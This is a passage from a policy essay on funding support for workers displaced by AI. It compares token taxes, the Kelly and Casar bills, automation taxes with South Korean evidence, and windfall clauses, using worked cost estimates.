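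The Brookings Institution published the newest plan, Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, in October 2026. It includes cost estimates and presents the insurance as a way to protect workers from disruption caused by AI. The cost of such insurance depends mostly on how many people qualify and how much each can draw. Under the old wage-insurance rules, 500,000 new claimants a year who all drew the full $10,000 would cost $5 billion, less than 0.1% of what American employers pay in wages. Retraining the same number would cost about €15 billion at the per-person price of France's career-change leave. California's training tax, at its current rate, could pay for about 12,000 full wage-insurance claims a year.

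A levy of 0.1% of pay could therefore cover a large wage-insurance scheme, even if the scheme saved nothing on other benefits. But workers would probably bear much of a payroll tax through lower wages. They would then be insuring one another against losses from AI, and the firms that gained most from AI would contribute little.

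## Taxes on AI use reserved for workers

A tax on AI use would collect money from the companies that sell AI instead of from every employer's pay bill. It would also ease a worry about payroll levies, which raise less when firms replace staff with software. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. Several American politicians now propose taxing AI use and reserving the money for workers. No such tax has a track record like that of training levies, so we can judge these plans only on their design and arithmetic.

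### Volume or price

AI companies split text into tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word, and charge business customers per million tokens. A token tax can be based on the number of tokens or on their price. Suppose a firm uses 50 billion tokens a year at $10 per million, for a bill of $500,000. A 3% tax on the price raises $15,000, and so does a fixed charge of 30 cents per million tokens. If the price then halves and the firm's usage stays the same, the 3% tax raises $7,500 and the fixed charge still raises $15,000.

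In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a 3% federal tax on the revenue from model use, which the government would redistribute "in some way" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). He said the tax was not in Anthropic's economic interest but was a reasonable solution. It would be fairly simple to collect because companies already record their sales.

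Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the fullest case for a token tax in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, although they mainly ask researchers to study one. They define it as a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale, so at a rate of 10%, a company that bills a customer $1 owes the government 10 cents. Only companies above a revenue threshold would pay, and governments could wait until AI profits became very large. The money would go to the country where the customer is billed, so a country without its own AI company could still collect.

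Irwin and colleagues do not quite settle whether their token tax should be based on volume or price. They prefer it to a tax on computing operations because a provider that halved the computation behind 1,000 tokens would halve its computing tax but owe the same token tax. That is true of a fixed charge per token. Under the percentage tax they propose, the amount owed would also fall if the provider passed its savings on to customers.

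Counting tokens is also difficult. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the model and the language, and many models generate reasoning tokens that customers never see. A dishonest provider could overstate tokens to its customers and understate them to the tax office. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model check the count from outside. If that failed, the tax office would charge for the average usage of that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect how the model generates its text. They acknowledge that the first two methods do not work yet. The third would expose trade secrets, so for now a tax on sales looks much easier to enforce than a tax on token counts.

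### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

The most detailed plan for spending such a tax on workers comes from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. He first proposed an AI Horizon Fund in a 2025 roadmap and introduced it as a bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, on 24 September 2026. The companies that benefit most from AI would pay into a dedicated federal trust fund, according to his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).

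Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes three taxes on the largest technology companies, covering digital advertising revenue, AI use, and AI firms' "excess profits". The tax on AI use is based on volume, measured in data rather than tokens. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that the bill taxes computational processing but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. That is about 1,700 words of English, so a contract of that length would count as one unit and a 10-megabyte video clip as a thousand. Processing the contract might replace a morning of a paralegal's work while processing the clip might replace none, so file size is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over, and a worse one than price.

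Roll Call asked Kelly's office how much the taxes would raise each year and got no immediate answer. The tax on excess profits would probably raise little at first from companies that sell mainly AI. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November report on its securities filing. Much of the early revenue might therefore come from advertising, which is less closely connected to lost jobs but yields much steadier revenue.

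The fund would start with a $30 billion loan from the Treasury, which it would repay over time, so it could begin spending before these taxes came in. Most training levies have no such money to draw on in a slump like Malaysia's in 1998. But if the taxes raised less than expected, the fund would owe the Treasury money it had already spent.

A council of experts, including people from labour, higher education and workforce development, would oversee the spending. South Africa's sector authorities had interested groups on their boards, but that alone did not protect the money. The bill would support small businesses and pay for "service-to-career pathways", which are paid placements leading to jobs that depend on human judgment, trust or physical presence. In Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the civil rights leader Al Sharpton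 says the bill funds job training and paid work that carries a credential. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, welcomes a large expansion of national service jobs for young people whom AI is squeezing out of entry-level work. Kelly's office collected these endorsements, which describe what supporters hope for and not how the council would divide the money.

Unemployment benefit could easily take the largest share of the money. The bill would guarantee at least 75% of a worker's old wage for 26 weeks. A bookkeeper who had earned $50,000 a year would get $721 a week, or $18,750 over the full period. States typically aim to replace about half of a worker's wage, up to a cap, so the extra would be at least $6,250. If a million such workers a year used all 26 weeks, the increase would cost at least $6.25 billion a year, not counting the council's spending on courses.

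A higher benefit for 26 weeks may be a sensible way to spend the tax revenue. Trade Adjustment Assistance and France's career-change leave both suggest that adults need an income to finish a long course, and the average French career-change course would take about 27 weeks at 35 hours a week. A 26-week benefit could therefore support a change of occupation if the rules let people study while they draw it. If the government paid the higher benefit to everyone who lost a job, nobody would have to prove that AI was the cause, but much of the money would go to people whom AI had not affected.

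### Jobs instead of courses

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, doubts that training is the right response. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, 2026), he compared paying only for training during mass unemployment to "offering swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic". His AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced on 6 August 2026, would instead pay for jobs through a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. Casar's model is the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Depression.

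The tax has an unusual base, as PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a site that tracks bills, explains. Companies that develop, adapt or sell access to large AI models would calculate two amounts each year and pay the larger:

token amount = 2% × the market value of the tokens processed

transaction amount = 3% × sales of AI services, including certain dealings with related companies

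A company that sells all its tokens at market prices would pay the 3%. The token amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the sales, which could happen if a company gave AI away inside its other products. A search company with $10 billion of AI sales that also processed tokens for free answers, bringing the total market value of its tokens to $20 billion, would owe $400 million instead of $300 million. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said the double test is meant to stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token.

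Both rates rise with unemployment, starting from 2% and 3% when the U-4 rate is at or below 5%. U-4 counts people looking for work plus those who have stopped looking because they think there are no jobs. American unemployment on the narrower headline measure was 4.0% in November 2026, according to the trade magazine HRD America, so the lowest rates would probably apply today. A tax that rises in a slump suits workers better than a payroll levy, which raises less in one. But the tax would rise whatever the cause of unemployment, so after a banking crisis AI companies would pay more for job losses they did not cause. The bill lets the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax only in extraordinary national emergencies.

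All the money would go into a trust fund. States, local governments, tribes, schools, colleges and non-profits would compete for grants to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, health, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be at least 30 hours a week, with health insurance like that of federal employees and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A person would have to do the main duties. Up to 20% of the fund could go to federal training programmes. A randomised trial of those programmes' predecessors found no measurable gain from adding training money.

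Tom Steyer proposed something similar in May 2026 while running for governor of California. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he promised to tax large technology companies "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data their AI processes. The money would go into a state wealth fund, which would help guarantee jobs in health care, housing construction and energy to people who lost work to AI. Steyer also promised training, apprenticeships and more unemployment insurance.

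Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* points out that the campaign never put a number on the fraction. A tenth of a cent per token would come to $1,000 per million tokens, far more than companies charge for them, while a ten-thousandth of a cent would come to $1 per million, a small surcharge on an expensive model but a prohibitive one on a cheap model.

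| | Kelly | Casar | Steyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The largest technology companies | Developers and sellers of large AI models | Technology companies, for large-scale corporate use |
| What the tax falls on | Digital advertising revenue, data that AI generates, and excess profits | The larger of 2% of token value and 3% of AI sales, with rates that rise with unemployment | Each unit of data processed, at an unstated fraction of a cent |
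| What it pays for | Higher unemployment benefit, paid placements, training, small-business support | Public-interest jobs, with up to 20% for training | Guaranteed jobs, training and apprenticeships |
| Progress in 2026 | Introduced in September with no co-sponsors | Introduced in August, with three co-sponsors by the end of that month | Campaign proposal |

The House sent Casar's bill to its education and workforce committee and its tax-writing committee, according to Congress's official record. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so Kelly and Casar will probably have to reintroduce theirs. The new Congress will be friendlier, because Democrats won both houses in November, as the law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. President Trump could still veto either bill. California's next governor also takes office in January and would need the legislature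 or the voters to approve a tax.

### What falling prices do to the revenue

Anthropic is the easiest company to use for an estimate because its securities filing gives its sales. Fortune reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. A 3% tax would raise about $2 billion a year.

This is a modest sum for what politicians want to fund. A 3% tax would need AI sales of $167 billion to raise the $5 billion a year that wage insurance for 500,000 people would cost. A payroll levy of 0.1% could also cover that. Employing a million people in public jobs at $60,000 a year each, including health insurance and paid leave, would cost $60 billion, and the 3% tax would need $2 trillion of AI sales to raise it.

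The price of AI is also falling quickly. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about thirteenfold a year. The table applies a single thirteenfold fall to all of Anthropic's sales and compares a 3% tax with a fixed charge per token that raises the same amount today.

| | Sales | 3% tax raises | Fixed charge raises |
|---|---|---|---|
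| Today | $68 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Price falls thirteenfold, volume unchanged | $5.2 billion | $0.16 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Price falls thirteenfold, volume rises fivefold | $26 billion | $0.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Price falls thirteenfold, volume rises thirteenfold | $68 billion | $2.0 billion | $27 billion |
| Price falls thirteenfold, volume rises twentyfold | $105 billion | $3.1 billion | $41 billion |

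The percentage tax keeps raising the same revenue only if volume grows as fast as the price falls. The fixed charge seems to do much better, but it would have risen from 3% to 39% of the price, so customers would buy less than the table assumes. After a second year like the first, the charge would be five times the price. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter that estimates that token prices fall about 200-fold a year, describes this as a choice between a tax that becomes confiscatory and one whose revenue collapses. Kelly's charge on each 10 kilobytes would face the same problem unless Congress kept changing the rate.

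So far, the collapse has not happened. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so a 3% tax would have raised $42 million in that quarter and $510 million a year later. Customers used far more AI, and many moved to better models instead of paying less for models as good as their old ones. Epoch AI's thirteenfold figure is for a fixed level of ability, so the average price customers pay falls more slowly. But Anthropic is one company in an exceptional year, and it may have taken some of its sales from rivals. A government could count on such growth for a few years, but it would be unwise to promise permanent benefits based on it.

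### Taxing a tool that firms use

Economists object that a token tax falls on an input, something firms buy to produce something else. Suppose a task costs $100 with AI and $102 with staff. A 3% tax raises the AI cost to $103, so the firm gives the task to staff. The task then costs $2 more than it would have without the tax, and the government collects nothing.

Casar calls slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug" because it gives workers time to adapt. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, argue that lawmakers have jumped to choosing a tax before deciding what they want it to achieve. The goal matters because the tax raises money only when firms use AI despite it, so a job saved by deterring AI use brings in no revenue. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, quotes Gordon and Patel's conclusion that an AI tax would "likely do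 far less than its supporters hope".

Irwin and colleagues avoid the objection by exempting businesses. They follow the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (summarised in Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, 2026) in wanting to tax AI services that people consume but not those that firms use in production. Such a tax works well as a general tax on consumption but badly as a way to charge firms for the effects of automation. At a 10% rate, a student with a $20 monthly chatbot subscription would pay $2 a month, while a company that had replaced its accounts department with AI would pay nothing. Irwin and colleagues also warn that firms that replace workers may pass the tax on to their customers, but this could happen only if those firms paid it.

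Casar's article, by contrast, calls for higher rates on big corporations than on individuals, and Steyer's campaign said consumers would not be taxed. Businesses are the more natural target if the money is for displaced workers, but a government that taxes them has to accept some of the waste that economists warn about.

Many economists would raise corporate taxes instead, which let firms use the cheapest methods and then take a share of the profit. Casar replies that profits may have little to do with AI, and that a tax on AI use would raise money even if layoffs came before AI companies made a profit. The second point is convincing for now because the leading AI companies owe no corporate income tax. It is weaker for firms that buy AI, since many are already profitable and would pay a corporate tax.

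Legislators also cannot decide who ultimately bears the cost. Casar wants AI providers to pay and consumers to be spared, but providers can raise their prices, and their business customers can then raise theirs. At 3%, the effect on shoppers would be tiny. Less of the cost would probably come out of wages than under a payroll levy, which is an advantage for a policy meant to help workers.

### Ways around the tax

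Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run. A firm that runs one on its own computers buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and checks built into the hardware, but they list both as research problems. For now, a low rate is better protection. Few firms would buy servers and hire engineers to avoid a 3% charge, though many might to avoid 39%. Because Casar's rates rise with unemployment, they would encourage the most avoidance when the fund most needed the money.

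Customers could also avoid the tax by buying from abroad. The AI Daily Brief objects that a tax on American providers works as a subsidy for foreign ones. A tax based on where the customer is, as Irwin and colleagues propose, would treat both alike if foreign sellers registered and paid. Large sellers might, but small ones would be hard to pursue. A single state such as California would have more trouble enforcing the tax, because a company with offices in several states could arrange to be billed in another.

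Smaller countries also face a political obstacle. When European governments taxed the sales of digital companies, most of them American, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues recommend that groups of countries act together, as the EU did with its data protection rules.

Taxing the machines that run AI would make its use harder to hide. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed charging large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, nearly as much as 3% of Anthropic's sales. Her proposal would let the money go to public lands, housing and infrastructure, without reserving any for workers. Senator Ron Wyden's plan to tax data centre operators' receipts gives priority to people harmed by AI. But data centres can move, and Ostertag (2026) warns in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a tax on computing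 power would drive investment abroad. A tax on tokens, charged where customers use them, would give operators no reason to move their data centres.

The hardest objection to answer is that a firm can eliminate a job with very few tokens. If the employer of the bookkeeper earning $50,000 replaces the work with $2,000 of tokens a year, a 3% tax collects $60, while the employer saves $3,825 in Social Security and Medicare taxes. A token tax would need a rate of about 190% to cancel that saving. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) presents the tax as a way to help offset the tax break for automating a job, but in this example a 3% tax would offset less than 2% of that break.

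Falling token prices make the mismatch worse. Once a cheap model can do the bookkeeping well, the employer has no reason to pay for a better one. A thirteenfold fall in price then cuts the token bill to $154 and the tax to less than $5. The tax therefore raises the least money from the jobs that AI has replaced most completely. Nearly all of the $50,000 that the firm no longer pays in wages goes to its owners or customers, and a token tax does not apply to it.

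## Taxes on robots and other automation

A token tax applies to all of a firm's AI use, whereas an automation tax is a charge on machines or software that replace labour, or the removal of tax breaks for buying them. In 2017 Bill Gates suggested taxing robots and spending the money on retraining. Most economists who support such a tax do so instead because they think existing taxes push firms to automate tasks that people could do at a lower real cost.

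### The tax gap between workers and machines

American employers owe payroll taxes on wages but no similar tax on machines. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated the full difference between the taxes on labour and those on equipment and software. It put the tax on labour at about 25.5% of what an employer spends on a worker, combining the 15.3% payroll tax, an average income tax of about 10%, and a small allowance for benefits that workers value at less than they cost. Including the welfare payments that people lose when they find work would add about 8 percentage points. For equipment and software, the paper estimated the tax on the income they generate after depreciation.

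| | Labour | Equipment and software |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2000 | about 25% | about 20% |
| 2010s | 25.5% | about 10% |
| After the 2017 tax reform | about 25% | about 5% |
| Best rates, by their calculation | 18.2% | 26.7% |

More generous write-offs explain about half of the fall in the right-hand column. Suppose a firm buys a $100,000 machine that lasts ten years. Traditionally, it would deduct $10,000 a year from its taxable profit, saving $2,100 a year at a corporate tax rate of 21%. With an immediate write-off, it deducts the whole price and saves $21,000 in the first year. The total is the same, but at 5% interest, having the money early is worth about $4,000.

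Firms deduct wages immediately, so an immediate write-off gives machines the same treatment under corporate tax. The rest of the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on machines comes from payroll and income taxes, which have no counterpart for machines. Firms can also deduct the interest on loans to buy a machine, which can turn the tax on it into a subsidy.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, moving to the best tax rates would raise employment by 4%. If that is politically impossible, they propose an automation tax of about 10%, under which a firm would automate a task only if the machine cut the task's cost by more than 10%. This would raise employment by 1.1%. A general tax on capital would work less well, because it would also make machines more expensive for jobs that machines should do, such as digging foundations. In their model, it would be better to cut the general tax on capital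 slightly while taxing automation.

An example shows why a government might want to block some automation. An employer pays $100 to have a worker do a task, and $25.50 of that goes in tax. The remaining $74.50 is just enough to make the work worthwhile for the worker. A machine can do the task for $95, so the employer buys it, and the worker does not find another job.

net gain to the country = firm's saving − tax revenue lost = $5 − $25.50 = −$20.50

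If the machine cost $60, the firm would save $40 and the country would gain $14.50. A 10% automation tax would stop the firm from buying the $95 machine but not the $60 one.

The result changes if the worker quickly finds another job at the same pay, because the government then loses no revenue and the $5 is a real gain. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* makes this objection about supermarket self-checkouts, arguing that cashiers can do other productive work once the machines take over. Some will, but most studies that Acemoglu and colleagues reviewed found that people who lose a job take a lasting pay cut of 5% to 25%.

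The best rates also depend on how much less people save when governments tax capital more. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a moderate response, while many economic models assume an extremely strong one, which would make high taxes on capital very damaging. There is also direct evidence that write-offs can create jobs. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared American counties that benefited a lot from faster write-offs with counties that benefited little. Employment rose about 2% more in the first group, with no change in wages. Some of those jobs may have come from other counties, but the finding suggests that tax breaks for equipment don't always lead firms to replace people.

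### When theory supports an automation tax

Most tax theory starts from a rule against taxing inputs, the things that firms use in production. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government should follow this rule even if its other taxes do some damage. Taxing inputs wastes output, which is also economists' objection to a token tax. The government does better by letting firms produce as cheaply as they can and then taxing what people earn or spend. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this rule and would not tax automation if the taxes on labour and capital were right. The case for an automation tax therefore depends on a problem that the government cannot fix more directly.

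*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models a government that can see what people earn but not what kind of worker they are. Robots in the model replace routine workers and make other workers more productive, which widens the pay gap. Suppose the government helps routine workers by giving generous support to anyone earning $40,000. An engineer could claim it too, by working fewer hours and earning $40,000. A tax on robots narrows the gap in hourly pay, which makes this less tempting and allows the government to be more generous.

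In the model, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% from 2028, 0.6% from 2038, and zero after that, because today's routine workers will have retired. Workers choose an occupation before their first job and can never change it, so the tax helps those already in routine work. Younger people can still choose, and supporting routine work too generously would weaken their reason to learn something else. The plan works only if governments keep to it, but each new government would be tempted to extend the tax to help the routine workers of its own time.

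In the model, automation also raises output so much that total tax revenue grows, which contradicts Gates's argument that a robot tax is needed to replace lost income tax. But the model's results might not apply to AI. If AI mainly replaced well-paid analysts and programmers, it could narrow the pay gap, and taxing it would then make inequality worse.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reach a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about the economy. Their formulas base the tax on the measured effect of robots on wages at different pay levels. According to Rebelo and colleagues, Costinot and Werning find that a small tax is justified and that, under some conditions, it should fall as automation advances.

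In *Inefficient Automation*, Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi give a reason to tax automation that does not depend on wanting to reduce inequality. Displaced workers need time to move to new work, and many cannot borrow to live on in the meantime. Suppose automating a department costs its workers $100,000 in wages this year and raises output by $110,000 next year. A firm that can borrow at 5% values next year's gain at about $104,800 today, so it automates. Workers who have run out of savings and would pay 20% for a loan would value the same gain at only about $91,700 today, even if they received all of it. Firms therefore automate too fast, and a temporary tax could slow them down.

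Governments could also deal with this problem by supporting people's incomes while they retrain, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did. Firms could then automate while displaced workers still had money to live on. An automation tax makes more sense where such support is missing or arrives too slowly.

These arguments don't make an automation tax a good way to raise money. The rates are low or temporary, and the tax, like a token tax, raises nothing from the firms it deters. It also wouldn't deter an employer from replacing a $50,000 bookkeeper with $2,000 of AI a year. That saving is far above Acemoglu and colleagues' 10% threshold, and a 5.1% tax on the AI would raise only about $100.

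### If wages stop being the main tax base

Rebelo and colleagues' reassuring result about revenue might not hold if AI greatly reduces the share of income that goes to workers, and a payroll levy would also raise less. Bloomberg Tax reports that the US government expects to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion in corporate taxes in 2026. Windfall Trust, a non-profit that studies the economic effects of AI, estimates that tax revenue in developed countries could fall by 15% in the worst case.

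In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood expect taxes on consumption to become the main source of revenue while AI is displacing workers, because the owners of AI still spend their income. Later, AI systems might use most of the economy's resources themselves, for instance to build more computing power. People's spending would then be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems. Taxing them more heavily at first would slow their growth and leave less to tax later.

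Lockwood acknowledges that consumption taxes are unpopular in the United States, even with exemptions for people on low incomes. The work is also theory about an economy that does not yet exist, so it gives little guidance on how to help someone who loses a job in 2027, beyond suggesting that governments should not rely on wages alone for long-term funding.

### South Korea's smaller tax credit

The closest thing to a real automation tax is South Korea's cut to a tax credit. Since 2002, firms there had been able to subtract part of the cost of new automation equipment from their tax bill. The government that took office in May 2017 reduced the credit for all but small firms starting in 2018, and newspapers called the change a robot tax.

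| | Credit in 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 7% | 7% |
| Medium-sized firms | 5% | 3% |
| Large firms | 3% | 1% |

A medium-sized firm that spent $100,000 on robots therefore paid $2,000 more tax than before. The government made the cut to help small firms compete with large ones, not in response to the spread of robots, so it is a useful natural experiment. *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun 2026), a dissertation with a chapter co-written with four other researchers, compares robot purchases in Korean and Japanese industries before and after the cut. Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots relative to their Japanese counterparts, with a margin of error from about 3% to 50%.

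That is a surprisingly large response to a 2% rise in cost. It is possible, since another study that Braun cites found that investment fell by 17% to 20% when firms lost a tax break of similar value. But South Korea also cut its credits for safety equipment and for large firms' research in the same package. Japan is an imperfect benchmark too, because it had its own credit. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that this credit increased robot adoption, so any change to it in those years would distort the comparison.

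The effect on jobs was weaker. An earlier version of the study, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), reported that affected firms increased employment. The 2026 version finds an average rise of 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. ITIF, a think tank that opposes robot taxes, emphasises this result in *Industries Impacted by Quasi Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026).

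Older and larger firms, which usually find it easier to raise money, increased their headcount by about 4%. Their pay bills did not rise measurably, which suggests that the new jobs were low-paid. Smaller and younger firms cut their investment and showed no clear increase in headcount. Kang, Lee and Quach studied the same reform and found that employment rose by about 3.8% in a group of mid-sized firms, while earnings per worker fell. The evidence that some firms added jobs is therefore fairly consistent, but the jobs seem to pay less than a displaced bookkeeper would hope for.

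Sales and profits also rose at the older and larger firms. Braun takes this as a sign that the old credit had paid for robots that were barely worth buying, which fits Acemoglu and colleagues' argument. But South Korea had more robots per worker than any other country, so such waste may be less common elsewhere. In Finland, firms that received a subsidy for new technology mostly used it to make new products and did not replace workers.

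AI has since revived the debate in South Korea. *Don't tax the robot* (2025), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, argues against both robot and token taxes.

### What counts as automation

The statistics behind these studies follow an international standard that defines a robot as a reprogrammable machine that handles objects and moves along at least three axes. Adachi notes that this definition excludes much automation equipment, including robot vacuum cleaners. It also excludes all stand-alone software, and so nearly everything that might replace an office worker.

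A broader definition covers too much. South Korea's list of equipment that qualified for the credit included design computers, order-management software, automatic warehouses, valves, backup power supplies and spinning machines that run at 6,000 metres a minute or more. Much of this equipment helps workers rather than replacing them. Even the same accounting package might eliminate a bookkeeper's job in one firm and let a bookkeeper in another take on more clients. Acemoglu and colleagues' tax would apply only to the first firm, but a tax inspector could not tell the two apart from their invoices.

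South Korea avoided the worst of these disputes by reducing a tax credit instead of taxing robots. A firm that wants a credit must show that its machine is on the list, while a firm that faces a tax has a reason to describe the same machine as something else. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked Bloomberg Tax, "What counts as one robot?", and no government has yet given an answer that covers AI.

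A government could instead charge firms whose pay bill falls relative to their sales. This would need no definition of a robot, but it would penalise a firm that outsourced its cleaning. It would also miss a new firm that used AI instead of a bookkeeper from the start.

A payroll levy is much easier to enforce than an automation tax. Employers already report wages to the tax office, and workers notice if the figures are wrong. Even after Malaysia extended its levy to many new employers, unpaid levies came to only about 9% of a year's collections. Firms can reduce what they owe by using contractors, but inspectors have long experience with this practice. However, the levy widens the tax gap between workers and machines, which an automation tax would narrow.

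### Write-offs and credits for keeping staff

Interest in taxing automation has grown in 2026. In April, OpenAI suggested that governments explore taxes related to automated labour, as well as higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income. The simplest step in the United States would be to end immediate write-offs, which Congress made permanent for most equipment in 2025. *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Brookings' summary of a paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, focuses on reducing these write-offs.

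Ending write-offs for all equipment would be easy to enforce, but it would apply to delivery vans and bakery ovens as well as robots. Ending them only for equipment that replaces workers would bring back the problem of defining that equipment.

It would also be a poor way to fund a permanent programme, because the government would collect a large sum early on and very little later unless investment kept growing. A firm that buys one $100,000 machine every year would pay $18,900 more tax in the first year and $16,800 more in the second if it had to spread each deduction over ten years. By the tenth year it would be deducting a tenth of the price of each of ten machines and would pay no more than before.

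Other proposals would pay firms to keep and retrain their staff. In *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan suggests a low, gradually rising tax on firms' use of tokens and a tax credit for extra training. A firm could use a third of the credit in each year that the trained worker stayed in employment, so a $3,000 credit would provide $1,000 a year for three years. The worker would not have to stay with the firm that trained them, so if that firm kept the credit when the worker left, it would have less to fear from poaching.

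Paying for results is sensible, but most trained workers would have stayed in work anyway. California's training tax, which also pays only for trainees who keep a job, has this problem. Rajan's credit could have it too unless the government limited the credit to workers whose jobs were at risk, but firms are better placed than officials to know who those workers are.

Rajan adds that a government could let firms use the credit only against their token tax. At a rate of 3%, a firm with a $500,000 AI bill would owe $15,000 a year, enough to claim the yearly $1,000 credit for 15 workers. This would limit the cost to the government. But a firm that replaced its staff with very cheap AI would owe almost no token tax, so it would gain almost nothing by retraining them.

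## Windfall clauses and public stakes in AI companies

If AI makes a few companies enormously rich, a token tax or an automation tax would leave most of the gain with their shareholders. In a windfall clause, an AI company promises to give away a share of its profits if they become extremely large. With a public stake, a government or public fund owns some of the company's shares, so the public gains whenever the other shareholders do.

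### A promise made before the profits arrive

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) outlined the idea in a short paper, *The Windfall Clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it in a longer report of the same name. The company would sign a contract with a distributor, a body that spends the money for the public's benefit. The money could, for example, fund retraining or an income for people who cannot find work because of AI. The company would sign before it had any serious prospect of windfall profits, while the promise still cost it little.

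The amount owed depends on the company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of world output, so the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. For example, if world output were $100 trillion, a firm earning $2 trillion would have a 2% share. The brackets work like income tax bands, though O'Keefe and colleagues offer them only as an illustration.

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this slice | Amount owed |
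|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $100 billion | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1 trillion | $200 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | nothing |
| Total | | $2 trillion | $209 billion |

The firm gives away about 10% of its total profit. It would pay 20 cents of each extra dollar of profit and keep the other 80, so it never has a reason to hold its profit down.

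These thresholds are very high. In 2018 Apple made a profit equal to about 0.06% of world output, and Saudi Aramco was the only company above 0.1%. Apple has since passed 0.1%, with a pre-tax profit of about $133 billion in its 2025 financial year against world output of about $117 trillion. It would have owed roughly $160 million. It would have needed almost nine times as much profit to reach the 20% bracket.

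An AI company could therefore eliminate many jobs and owe very little. With world output at $100 trillion, a company earning $500 billion a year would owe $4 billion, less than the $5 billion that full wage insurance for 500,000 people would cost. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause suits only extreme outcomes and that other policies would have to deal with the rest.

### Why directors could sign, and who has

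Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars might seem to breach their duty. Many large companies register in Delaware, where judges rarely overrule directors' decisions but expect gifts to be reasonable. As a guide, they use the limit on the tax deduction for corporate donations, which is 10% of taxable income. In the one Delaware case on this point, the court approved a gift that one side valued at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

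O'Keefe and colleagues argue that judges should assess a windfall clause by its expected cost when the directors adopt it, as they would with share options that later turn out to be worth billions. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, which would oblige it to give away $488 billion a year. They discount the payments by 10% for each year of delay, multiply by 1%, and get a present cost of about $650 million, or 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Their formula shrinks distant payments faster than a standard 10% discount rate, which gives about $1.1 billion. That is still affordable for a large technology company.

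The legal argument weakens as the windfall gets closer. If the company had a 10% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the promise would cost about $207 billion today, more than most companies are worth. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive.

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came close in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment and left anything above that to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead. The cap ended once investors had begun to expect very large profits, which is when a windfall clause would matter most.

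Anthropic said in October that it would commit 5% of its stock to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). Investors had valued the company at close to $1 trillion, so the stake would be worth about $50 billion, regardless of the company's profits. But the fund is inside the company, which has said little about who will benefit beyond mentioning non-profits and "specific populations". Displaced workers could be one of these populations, though nobody outside the company could require it.

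### Plans for a public stake

Several politicians, and OpenAI itself, want the public to own part of the AI industry.

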